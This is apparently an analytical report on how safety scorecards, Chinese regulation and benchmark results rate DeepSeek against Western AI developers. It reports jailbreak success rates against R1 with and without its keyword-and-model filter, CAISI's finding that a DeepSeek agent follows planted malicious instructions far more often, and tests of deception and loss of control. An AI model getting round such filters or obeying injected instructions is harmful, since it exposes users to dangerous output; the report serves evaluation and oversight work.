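Open weights and detailed technical papers explain much of the difference between the two indexes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI scored zero on all four indicators for basic model information. DeepSeek scored three of the four, plus a point for releasing its weights. Without those four points, DeepSeek would have been seven points behind OpenAI instead of three.

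Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score. IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights, but the first two averaged 81 points and the other three averaged 30. Outsiders can learn from the weights how a model is built, but not what data the company used, how many people use the model or what the company does about misuse.

Meta's low score is another reason DeepSeek looks competitive. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Mistral 37. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford University (2025). DeepSeek was new to the index in 2025, so there is no earlier score to show whether it had become more open, but some of its Western rivals' scores had fallen closer to its own.

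The way the researchers collected evidence probably lowered DeepSeek's score. They invited companies to submit their own reports, which could include unpublished information, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and four others did. The researchers themselves compiled the reports for DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and the image generator Midjourney, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents they might have missed.

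Companies that submitted a report averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. DeepSeek had the second-highest score of those six, behind Anthropic. Submitting a report wouldn't necessarily have raised its score to 54, because companies with more to disclose are also more likely to submit one. But DeepSeek came within three points of OpenAI, which did submit a report, so DeepSeek's public documents compare better with OpenAI's than the scores alone suggest.

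This result is still about transparency. DeepSeek has published more that would help a researcher reproduce R1 than OpenAI has for o3, but the number of chips DeepSeek used is little help in understanding how it would respond to a dangerous capability.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He weighted the seven categories in its July 2025 scorecard by how much he thought they mattered and how well the evidence could measure them.

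| Category | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
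| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **1%** |

DeepSeek got most of its single point from the category on boosting safety research, which covers both a company's own safety research and whether it gives outside researchers deep access to its models. The Future of Life Institute found no safety research publications from DeepSeek, so its 8% in this category most likely reflects its open weights. DeepSeek scored 2% for preventing scheming, the same as OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Microsoft.

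On Stein-Perlman's scorecard, DeepSeek got 0% for sharing information about risks, while xAI got 28%. In Stanford's Transparency Index, DeepSeek scored more than twice as high as xAI. The two scorecards reward different information. Stein-Perlman thinks companies should share what they know about incidents, risks and capabilities but keep some research on improving capabilities to themselves. The Transparency Index gives points for details about training methods that a competitor could use to build a more capable model. The openness that helps DeepSeek on the index may therefore be a concern under Stein-Perlman's criteria.

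The security category also fits DeepSeek poorly. It covers protecting a model's weights and code from even the most skilled hackers, and DeepSeek publishes its weights. DeepSeek could still protect its code and unreleased models, but it has less to gain from doing so. The poor fit made almost no difference to the ranking, since the top scorer in the category, Google DeepMind, got only 5%.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. Stein-Perlman wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and described the scores and weights as largely judgement calls. After Stein-Perlman announced the ratings in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader objected that they were guesswork and asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant. The difference between DeepSeek's 1% and xAI's 3% is too small to mean much, but a few doubtful judgements could not explain the far larger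 gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic.

### Scorecards from 2026

The AI Safety Index appears to be the only scorecard of this kind that published a new rating of DeepSeek in 2026, an F in July. DeepSeek's other two scores are from 2025, before V4, so only the F takes the company's newer models into account.

### How independent are the scorecards?

The scorecards share some of their evidence and methods. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's list of research publications. SaferAI cited AI Lab Watch for evidence about xAI. All three rate Anthropic above xAI, but those ratings are not fully independent.

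This borrowing affects DeepSeek less than it affects the large Western companies, because there was very little borrowed evidence that could have lowered DeepSeek's grade. DeepSeek had no framework for SaferAI to analyse, and the institute's staff searched for its research publications themselves.

A more serious problem is that the evaluators all relied on the same public documents. DeepSeek answered neither the institute's survey nor Stanford's request for a report. SaferAI, METR and the institute all found that it had no published framework, but their agreement adds no further evidence about the company because they checked the same fact. If DeepSeek keeps some safety work private, all of them would have missed it.

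The Transparency Index comes closest to a second opinion. Its researchers wrote their own indicators, collected their own evidence and published their reason for each score. One of them, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores. The index overlaps with the AI Safety Index on a few subjects, including bug bounties, whistleblowing and outside testing, and both used R1 as DeepSeek's model in December 2025. Most of its other indicators cover subjects that the safety scorecards leave out, such as energy use and the sources of training data. Stanford's result is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek is not unusually secretive as a company, but weak evidence about whether it deserves its low safety grades.

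## Does a low grade mean missing safety work or missing disclosure?

A low grade can mean missing safety work or missing disclosure, and DeepSeek's grades reflect some of both. The company had tested R1 for harmful answers more thoroughly than a reader would guess from its grades. But those tests covered subjects such as discrimination and crime rather than biological weapons or loss of control. Chinese regulation only partly excuses that gap, because official guidance encourages developers to test for severe risks even though no binding national rule requires it.

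### The case against the grades

The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failing grades in July 2025, but cautioned that the norms it was scoring, such as self-governance and information sharing, were "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It also argued that Chinese companies had less need to govern themselves because they already answered to regulators.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou run the same safety test before a launch. The San Francisco company publishes its results in a system card, and the Hangzhou company gives its results to a regulator. Their users may be equally safe, but the Index's reviewers can see only the published results.

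Some indicators also depend on institutions outside China. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators concern a G7 reporting process, the European Union's code of practice and the Seoul summit commitments. DeepSeek signed similar commitments in China, but they have no indicator of their own.

This objection was stronger in July 2025, before some American states passed laws of their own. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute, it requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Some of what Western companies publish is therefore no longer voluntary. Chinese companies file their assessments with officials, so part of the difference in disclosure may come from the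 law rather than from corporate culture.

### What Chinese rules require of DeepSeek

China has no single AI law. Its regulators issue separate rules for particular technologies and uses, an approach that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision."

The most important of these for DeepSeek are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which require a company that offers a chatbot to the public to register it with the government. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and reports that 302 systems had registered by the end of 2024. The tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

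A Chinese national standard sets out how a company should assess its service for this purpose. The standard is formally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute notes that regulators refer to it when judging whether a company has met the binding measures, so in practice companies have to follow it. Breaking the binding rules can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, suspension of the service or removal from app stores. A Western company that breaks a purely voluntary safety framework does not face such penalties.

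Since 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Mills reports that regulators sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes labelling as one of the main reasons enforcement intensified in 2026. Companies are also legally required to report incidents.

| Rule or document | Legal force | Does it cover severe risks? |
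|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | No, mainly content and discrimination |
| Content-labelling measures (2025) | Binding | No |
| Security standard for generative AI (2025) | Voluntary, but regulators rely on it | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Yes, including weapons and loss of control |
| Shanghai standard on testing large models | Draft | Yes, but detailed tests cover only cyberattacks |
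| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding | Only through a general clause on AI risk |
| AI ethics review measures (2026) | Binding, on a trial basis | Partly, for some highly autonomous systems |

The binding rules deal with real harms, but a company could obey all of them without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that no national regulation or standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly addressed frontier risks or explained how to assess them. A local rule in Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but it does not apply to DeepSeek, which is based in another province.

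Framework 2.0, from September 2025, goes much further than the binding rules. It warns that people could lose control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and calls for developers to test their models regularly for signs that they could escape human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the new version discussed catastrophic risks and open-source models in more depth than the first. Carnegie also cautioned that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China and everywhere else.

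DeepSeek therefore had official encouragement to test for severe risks, though no legal duty. A company that followed Framework 2.0 closely would do much of what the Index's risk assessment criteria call for. It might still keep the results private, but it could not reasonably claim that such tests are unnecessary under Chinese policy.

### New rules in 2026

China's rules on severe risks changed only slightly in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, it contains a general clause under which the government will strengthen its monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The clause gives regulators a basis for later rules but does not specify tests for DeepSeek to run.

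The measures on AI ethics review come closest to a binding rule on severe risks. Ten regulators issued them on 1 April, as Trivium China reported in *New AI ethics review rules include "high-risk" activity list* (2026). Developers must submit some projects to expert review, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-critical or health-risk settings, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*. Because that requirement depends on where a system will be used, it could exclude a general-purpose chatbot with extensive knowledge of pathogens.

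The Future of Life Institute did not include these measures in its list of binding national rules, although they appeared two months before it stopped collecting evidence. The omission probably made little difference to DeepSeek's grade, since a new legal duty isn't evidence that the company had carried out any assessments.

Most other work in 2026 concerned narrower problems or had not become law. Standards bodies turned to AI agents, which can take actions such as running software or sending messages. Their work dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It also included limits on how independently an agent can act. China Briefing describes a draft standard for classifying AI applications by risk, whose categories include physical safety and influence over people's thinking.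 Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models because of concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

Two later developments could matter more for DeepSeek. According to Mills, regulators published version 3.0 of the governance framework in September and extended it to AI agents and open-source models. On 3 November China's planning agency said it was speeding up work on an AI law, with safety standards for the whole life of a model. It also said developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, as 凤凰网 reported in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). If the final law makes companies disclose these things to the public, outsiders will no longer have to guess what silence means, but they will still have to guess if companies disclose them only to officials.

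### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

DeepSeek published its fullest account of its safety testing in September 2025, alongside its *Nature* paper on R1. The company described the safeguards on its own service and reported how R1 performed with and without them.

The main safeguard is a two-step filter. Software first checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, another DeepSeek model, V3, reads the conversation and compares R1's answer with 11 written safety standards. The service can then withdraw the answer. One standard rules out advice on making weapons, drugs or controlled biochemicals. Another requires answers to comply with local laws and policies.

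DeepSeek tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks and wrote 1,120 test questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English. It also combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreaks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the answers, and DeepSeek reported that the model's verdicts agreed with human judgements in more than 95 per cent of a sample.

| Test | R1 with filter | R1 without filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o |
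|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks, average safety score (higher is better) | 95.0% | 85.9% | 94.6% | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek's questions, unsafe answers (lower is better) | 8.5% | 25.2% | 10.7% | 9.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek's questions with jailbreaks, unsafe answers (lower is better) | 4.3% | 85.9% | 26.2% | 12.1% | 30.4% |

With its filter, R1 did about as well as three Western competitors, and better than all of them against jailbreaks, mostly because it refused 87.3 per cent of the jailbreak questions. Without the filter, it gave unsafe answers to nearly all of them. When DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages, R1 scored slightly below Claude with the filter and about the same as GPT-4o without it.

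For people who use DeepSeek's website, the fair comparison is R1 with its filter, because the results for Western models include those companies' own filters. People who download the weights get R1 without the filter, so the results without the filter apply to them. DeepSeek acknowledged the problem and advised developers to add a similar filter to their own services, but it can't make them.

These are substantial tests, and DeepSeek published a result that reflects very badly on its open-weight model. But the tests measure whether R1 refuses harmful requests, not how much it could help with a serious attack. DeepSeek sorted its own questions into 28 subjects, including religious discrimination, gambling, cybercrime and academic ethics. None was specifically about biological or chemical weapons, or about a model escaping human control.

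The topics DeepSeek tested resemble those Chinese regulators test for when a company registers a chatbot. Regulation may therefore have influenced what DeepSeek measured as well as what it published. That would partly explain why tests for severe risks are missing, but it would also mean that DeepSeek had not run them, rather than that it had run them without publishing the results.

DeepSeek took some of its benchmark figures from a public leaderboard in April 2025, so it was already comparing R1's safety with that of other models two months before the July 2025 Index's evidence cutoff. Its F for risk assessment in that Index reflected a lack of disclosure as well as a lack of severe-risk testing. But April was three months after R1's release, so the comparison is not evidence that DeepSeek tested R1 thoroughly before releasing it.

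### What the Index recorded

The R1 tests were public well before the evidence cutoff for the Index's December 2025 edition, but DeepSeek's column in the risk assessment sheet was blank. This was defensible under the Index's definitions because DeepSeek's material covered none of the six indicators.

The recommendations are harder to defend. In December the Future of Life Institute told DeepSeek to publish "system cards and basic model evaluations". DeepSeek had already published basic safety evaluations of R1 in September, with comparisons to other companies' models. Asking DeepSeek to test for dangerous capabilities and publish results when it releases a model would have been more accurate.

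The Index also has no obvious place for refusal tests that a company runs and publishes itself. They do not count as dangerous-capability evaluations, and the current harms domain relies on benchmarks run by outsiders, so a company may get little credit in either domain for publishing its own tests.

| What DeepSeek disclosed or signed | Date | How the Index treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI safety commitments | December 2024 | A little credit for signing |
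| Safety tests of R1 | September 2025 | Not in the December 2025 risk assessment sheet |
| Work on national safety standards | By November 2025 | Named as progress in December 2025 |
| Concordia AI's assessment of V4-Pro | November 2026 | Too late for the July 2026 grades |
| Summary of its systemic-risk policy | December 2026 | Too late for the July 2026 grades |

The institute noticed DeepSeek's work on standards, so it did not ignore everything the company did in China. The clearest omission is the R1 tests, which had lost most of their relevance by July 2026, when DeepSeek's flagship was V4.

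### The commitments DeepSeek signed

DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. The commitments cover safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, disclosure and safety research.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared this document with the Seoul commitments and found some identical wording. Companies that signed either one promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models and to be open about what those models can and cannot do. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also notes the close resemblance.

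The Seoul commitments are built around red lines, which are levels of risk a company promises not to cross. The Chinese commitments have more on the security of data and critical infrastructure. They also include a promise to take suitable safety measures for open-source projects, which applies directly to DeepSeek.

Singer also argues that the Chinese commitments carry extra weight because the industry ministry backs them. An earlier pledge from the same alliance helped shape China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signs may therefore expect the commitments to become law, whereas a Western company that ignores a voluntary pledge might risk only its reputation. The reviewer who dismissed the Chinese commitments as "generic" had a point about the text, but may have underestimated the pressure on companies to follow it.

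The commitments also weaken the argument that transparency is a foreign standard. In a Chinese document with official backing, DeepSeek promised to test for severe threats and be open about its models' limitations. It released V4 sixteen months later, and the Future of Life Institute found no published tests for such threats. DeepSeek therefore also fell short of a Chinese standard for disclosure, and perhaps for testing.

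### DeepSeek's first risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, by which it means the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for identifying, measuring and reducing these risks throughout a model's life. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

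DeepSeek now sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The tier depends on how the model compares with other models in each of the four areas. The table follows the description in 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | When DeepSeek may release the weights |
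|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After it passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models that companies keep under their own control | After a red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to those leading controlled models | Only if the remaining risk is well below the red lines, and with the committee's approval |

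Suppose a new model is mediocre at biology but as good at hacking as the best closed model. It would be L1 for biological risk and L3 for cyberattacks, so the committee would have to approve the release of its weights. DeepSeek could still offer the model on its own website, because it decides that separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

One part of the policy directly addresses the weakness in the R1 results. For every model it plans to release as open weights, DeepSeek says it will run tests in all four areas without the filters that protect its own service. That is the right condition to test, because people who download the weights don't get those filters.

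The tiers are a weaker safeguard because they compare a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed level of harm. If another company releases a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This is partly reasonable, since a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is freely available, but it lets the least cautious developer influence how closely DeepSeek examines its own models. The red lines could limit the problem if they are strict and specific. DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI has also tested a DeepSeek model for a fee.

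The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, legal and product, and outside experts join when DeepSeek thinks it necessary. The committee can refuse a release, and reviewers had previously found no named body at DeepSeek with that power. However, most of its members work for DeepSeek, whose models they review. 刘 cautions that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will stick to such policies when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

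It is also unclear from the policy whether DeepSeek was writing down existing practice or starting something new. The committee's full name, which refers to the ethics of AI science and technology, echoes the ethics review rules from April, and the policy appeared a month after the planning agency called for more disclosure. Regulation may therefore have prompted DeepSeek to act. If so, Chinese rules would help explain its safety work as well as its silence.

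### The reply to the charge of bias

The best argument for the low grades is that nobody outside DeepSeek can check work it keeps private. If reviewers gave credit for tests that might exist, a careless company could earn the same grade as a careful one by saying nothing. Filing with a regulator doesn't solve this, because outsiders can't see what the regulator asked for, and the registration tests mainly cover content.

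Z.ai's survey responses are also evidence that Chinese law alone does not explain DeepSeek's failure to reply. Z.ai operates under the same national rules, yet it described its safety practices to the institute, an American non-profit, in December 2025 and July 2026. DeepSeek may have had less reason to reply, since nearly half of the questions concerned whistleblowing policies and it had never published such a policy, but it could have answered the rest.

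National law cannot explain why DeepSeek scored lower than the other two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. In July 2026, both finished about 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek, nearly half the gap between DeepSeek and Meta.

The reviewers' phrase "complete passivity" is a fair criticism of relying on regulators alone. When no binding rule covers severe risks, a company that does only what the law requires leaves those risks unexamined. But the institute had not shown that DeepSeek limited itself to legal requirements, and the new policy goes beyond what national law clearly requires.

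The charge of bias still has some merit. The Future of Life Institute admits that it isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to keep its own voluntary promises, which are common in America, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. Its reviewers can read an American company's promises on its website, but they have to infer how a Chinese company responds to a draft standard, and cautious reviewers will give less credit for conduct they have to infer.

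### How much of the gap can each explanation account for?

DeepSeek scored 2.19 points lower than Anthropic in July 2026. We can use the published grades to set rough limits on how much of that gap bias or secrecy could explain. These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together.

Indicators that depend on outside institutions explain very little of the gap. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators cover the G7 process, the European code, the Seoul commitments, the institute's survey and its statement on superintelligence. If DeepSeek got nothing for any of these five and reviewers weighted all ten equally, leaving the five out would double its information-sharing score, from between 0.7 and 1.0 to between 1.4 and 2.0. Its overall score would rise by 0.12 to 0.17, less than a tenth of the gap, and it would still get an F.

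The credit reviewers give for Chinese regulation could explain more of the gap. They appear to have given the most in December 2025, when DeepSeek scored 1.02. With that score in July 2026, DeepSeek would have been 1.64 points behind Anthropic, a gap a quarter smaller than the actual one. The gap with Meta would have shrunk by about two-thirds, from 0.85 to 0.30. These figures probably overstate the effect of regulation, since other changes in the grading also helped DeepSeek in December.

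Secret safety work could in principle explain even more of the gap. If DeepSeek had privately matched Anthropic on both risk assessment and safety frameworks, full credit for that work would have added between 0.60 and 0.95 to its overall score, judging by the letter grades. That is roughly 27 to 43 per cent of the gap. Much of the rest concerns things that are public by nature, such as safety research papers.

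DeepSeek may well have done some safety work privately, but there is no sign that it came close to Anthropic's. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, though with serious gaps. However, DeepSeek reported no tests for severe risks in its long published account of R1's safety. Fear of helping attackers might be a reason to leave out the details of a biological weapons test, but not to hide that it had taken place. The likeliest explanation is that in 2025 DeepSeek worked on harmful content and did little about severe risks.

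The disclosures from November and December 2026 would help DeepSeek's score if the next edition covers the company. If DeepSeek's new policy earned a grade between xAI's D and Meta's C- for safety frameworks, and Concordia AI's assessment added a full point for risk assessment, its July score would rise from 0.47 to between 0.69 and 0.97. That is at best a D-, about level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and more than a point behind Google DeepMind.

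## Do practice grades predict how the models behave?

Practice grades predict behaviour only weakly. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best practice grades and also the best results on three of the four sets of safety benchmarks in the AI Safety Index. Among the other six companies, practice grades barely predicted how a model behaved. DeepSeek's V4 refused far more harmful requests than R1 had, yet the company's overall grade fell from a D to an F when V4 replaced R1 as its flagship.

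### Leaving out current harms

Overall grades already include test results through the current harms domain, so comparing the two would be partly circular. A fairer comparison uses a practice average, which is the unweighted average of a company's scores in the other five domains.

DeepSeek scored higher for current harms than its practice average in every edition. Based on the Future of Life Institute's figures, it scored 0.85 for current harms and averaged 0.27 for practice in July 2025, and the December 2025 scores were 1.67 and 0.89. Judging by the letter grades, its July 2026 scores were between 0.7 and 1.0 for current harms and about 0.4 for practice. xAI had the opposite pattern in December 2025, with 0.57 for current harms and 1.30 for practice. Reviewers evidently thought DeepSeek's outcomes were less bad than its practices, though some of the credit in its current-harms score was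 for labelling AI-generated content rather than for how its models behaved.

### What the benchmarks measure

Stanford's HELM Safety has five tests, including HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, BBQ, which looks for social bias, and XSTest, which checks that a model refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones. In December 2025, every model scored at least 0.92 out of 1 on four of the tests. HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5, so HarmBench accounts for most of the differences in the average.

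AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The categories include cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, surveillance and defamation. A model's score is the share of prompts it appropriately refuses.

TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The Center for AI Safety uses six tests, which cover attacks on AI agents, refusal of hazardous virology questions, overconfidence, lying under pressure, deception in text-based games, and harmful actions in text adventures. Lower scores are better. The Future of Life Institute values this set of tests because results don't automatically improve as models become more capable.

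These were the results in December 2025.

| Company | Practice average | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.72 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 38.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.42 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 51.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.07 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 67.8 |
| xAI | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 55.0 |
| Z.ai | 1.14 | No result | 0.55 | 0.62 | 65.3 |
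| Meta | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 65.1 |
| **DeepSeek** | **0.89** | **0.87** | **0.48** | **0.62** | **62.9** |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.89 | No result | 0.79 | 0.62 | 71.3 |

The average TrustLLM scores are too close to distinguish the eight companies, which all scored between 0.60 and 0.64. Differences on individual measures also cancel out in the average. R1, for example, had the best score for truthfulness (0.61) and the worst for fairness (0.38).

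### Working out the correlation

The institute doesn't publish a comparison of practice and behaviour, but its figures are enough to calculate one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation starts by squaring the difference between each company's two ranks. DeepSeek and Alibaba tie on practice, so each gets a rank of 7.5, the average of seventh and eighth place.

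| Company | Rank on practice | Rank on AIR-Bench | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Meta | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **DeepSeek** | **7.5** | **7** | **0.25** |
| Alibaba Cloud | 7.5 | 3 | 20.25 |
| Total | | | 41.5 |

For eight companies, the correlation is:

1 − (6 × 41.5) ÷ (8 × 63) = 1 − 249 ÷ 504 ≈ 0.5

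The same calculation with the Center for AI Safety's averages gives about 0.6. Both figures suggest a moderate link, but they depend on the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Without those two companies, the correlation nearly disappears, at about −0.1 for AIR-Bench and 0.1 for the Center's set.

Eight companies are also too few for a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 to be strong evidence of a link. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.74, in either direction, about one time in twenty, and would reach 0.5 or 0.6 more often than that.

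The AIR-Bench figure has another weakness. Stanford had not tested the flagship models of Z.ai and Alibaba, so the institute used results for GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 235B instead of GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max. Excluding them raises the correlation to about 0.8, but only six companies remain.

The two behaviour benchmarks also measure different qualities. The correlation between AIR-Bench and the Center's set is only about 0.2, lower than either one's correlation with the practice grades. Among the six companies below Anthropic and OpenAI, the two benchmark rankings are almost exact opposites (a correlation of −0.9), so no practice grade could predict both.

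### The exceptions: xAI and Alibaba

xAI outranked DeepSeek on practice but did worse on AIR-Bench, with 0.40 to R1's 0.48. It also did slightly worse on HELM Safety. By then xAI had a published safety framework and some published test results, while DeepSeek had neither a framework nor any entry on its risk assessment sheet. xAI's paperwork had not made Grok 4 better at refusing the kinds of request in AIR-Bench.

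Alibaba is the clearer exception. Its practice average was the same as DeepSeek's, and neither company had a framework, but Alibaba's model scored 0.79 on AIR-Bench, 0.31 more than R1 and better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap with R1 was largest for societal risks, such as surveillance, where R1 appropriately refused 51 per cent of requests and Alibaba's model 86 per cent.

Both exceptions reverse on the Center for AI Safety's tests. xAI's Grok 4 did better than DeepSeek's R1 there, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did worse than every other model. Part of Grok 4's advantage came from virology, where it refused 45 per cent of the hazardous questions and R1 refused none.

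The virology results suggest that practice may predict behaviour better when both concern the same risk. In December 2025, only models from Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI refused any of the virology questions, and all three companies had safety frameworks that covered biological risks. No models from the three companies without a framework refused any. Google DeepMind and Meta also had frameworks, but their models refused none. A framework may therefore make refusals more likely without guaranteeing them.

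### Repeating the test in July 2026

The comparison is rougher for the July 2026 edition because the Future of Life Institute published only letter grades for the domains and had no benchmark results for Meta's Muse Spark. The practice averages below use the number equivalent of each letter grade.

| Company | Practice average, from letters | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
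|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.52 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| **DeepSeek** | **0.14** | **0.80** | **0.78** | **0.57** | **60.2** |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

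The correlation between practice grades and AIR-Bench is about 0.3, or zero without Anthropic and OpenAI. For the Center's set, it is about 0.8, or 0.6 without those two companies. On its face, the second result is good evidence that practice grades had become more informative.

The correlation is weaker than it first appears. Alibaba had no result for attacks on agents, a test on which most of its rivals did badly, so its average covers only the other five tests. If every company's average covers those same five, the correlation falls to about 0.7, or 0.3 without the leaders. DeepSeek also moves up from seventh to fifth, ahead of Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

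Converting letters to numbers also loses information, since an F counts as zero even if the hidden score was 0.6. Subtracting a plausible score for current harms from the overall scores gives xAI, Alibaba and Z.ai practice averages between 0.64 and 0.78, too close to rank. Depending on their true order, the correlation with AIR-Bench could range from roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

Z.ai was the most striking exception in this edition. It received an F in three of the five practice domains, but its GLM 5.1 model had the best AIR-Bench score, at 0.94.

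### Using old grades to predict new behaviour

A stricter test of prediction is to compare the practice averages from December 2025 with the benchmark results from seven months later, in July 2026. Across the seven companies that have both, the correlation is about 0.05 for AIR-Bench and 0.7 for the Center's five shared tests.

The December grades predicted which new models would refuse the most AIR-Bench requests no better than chance. Companies with low grades improved the most. Z.ai's score rose by 0.39, xAI's by 0.37 and DeepSeek's by 0.30, while Anthropic's fell by 0.04. Companies with low scores had more room to improve, and Z.ai's two results come from models of different sizes. But xAI's and DeepSeek's scores rose while their practice grades were falling.

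The result for the Center's tests is better, but with seven companies it is still just short of statistical significance. Readers can reasonably expect a model from Anthropic or OpenAI to behave better than one from DeepSeek on most safety tests, but small differences in practice grades are not a sound basis for choosing among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

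The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. DeepSeek did much worse on CAISI's tests than most of the Index's benchmarks would suggest.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. Most measured capability, but CAISI also ran security tests.

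| Test | DeepSeek's R1-0528 | American comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered when testers used a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Likelihood that an agent follows malicious instructions planted in its task | 12 times as high | Baseline |

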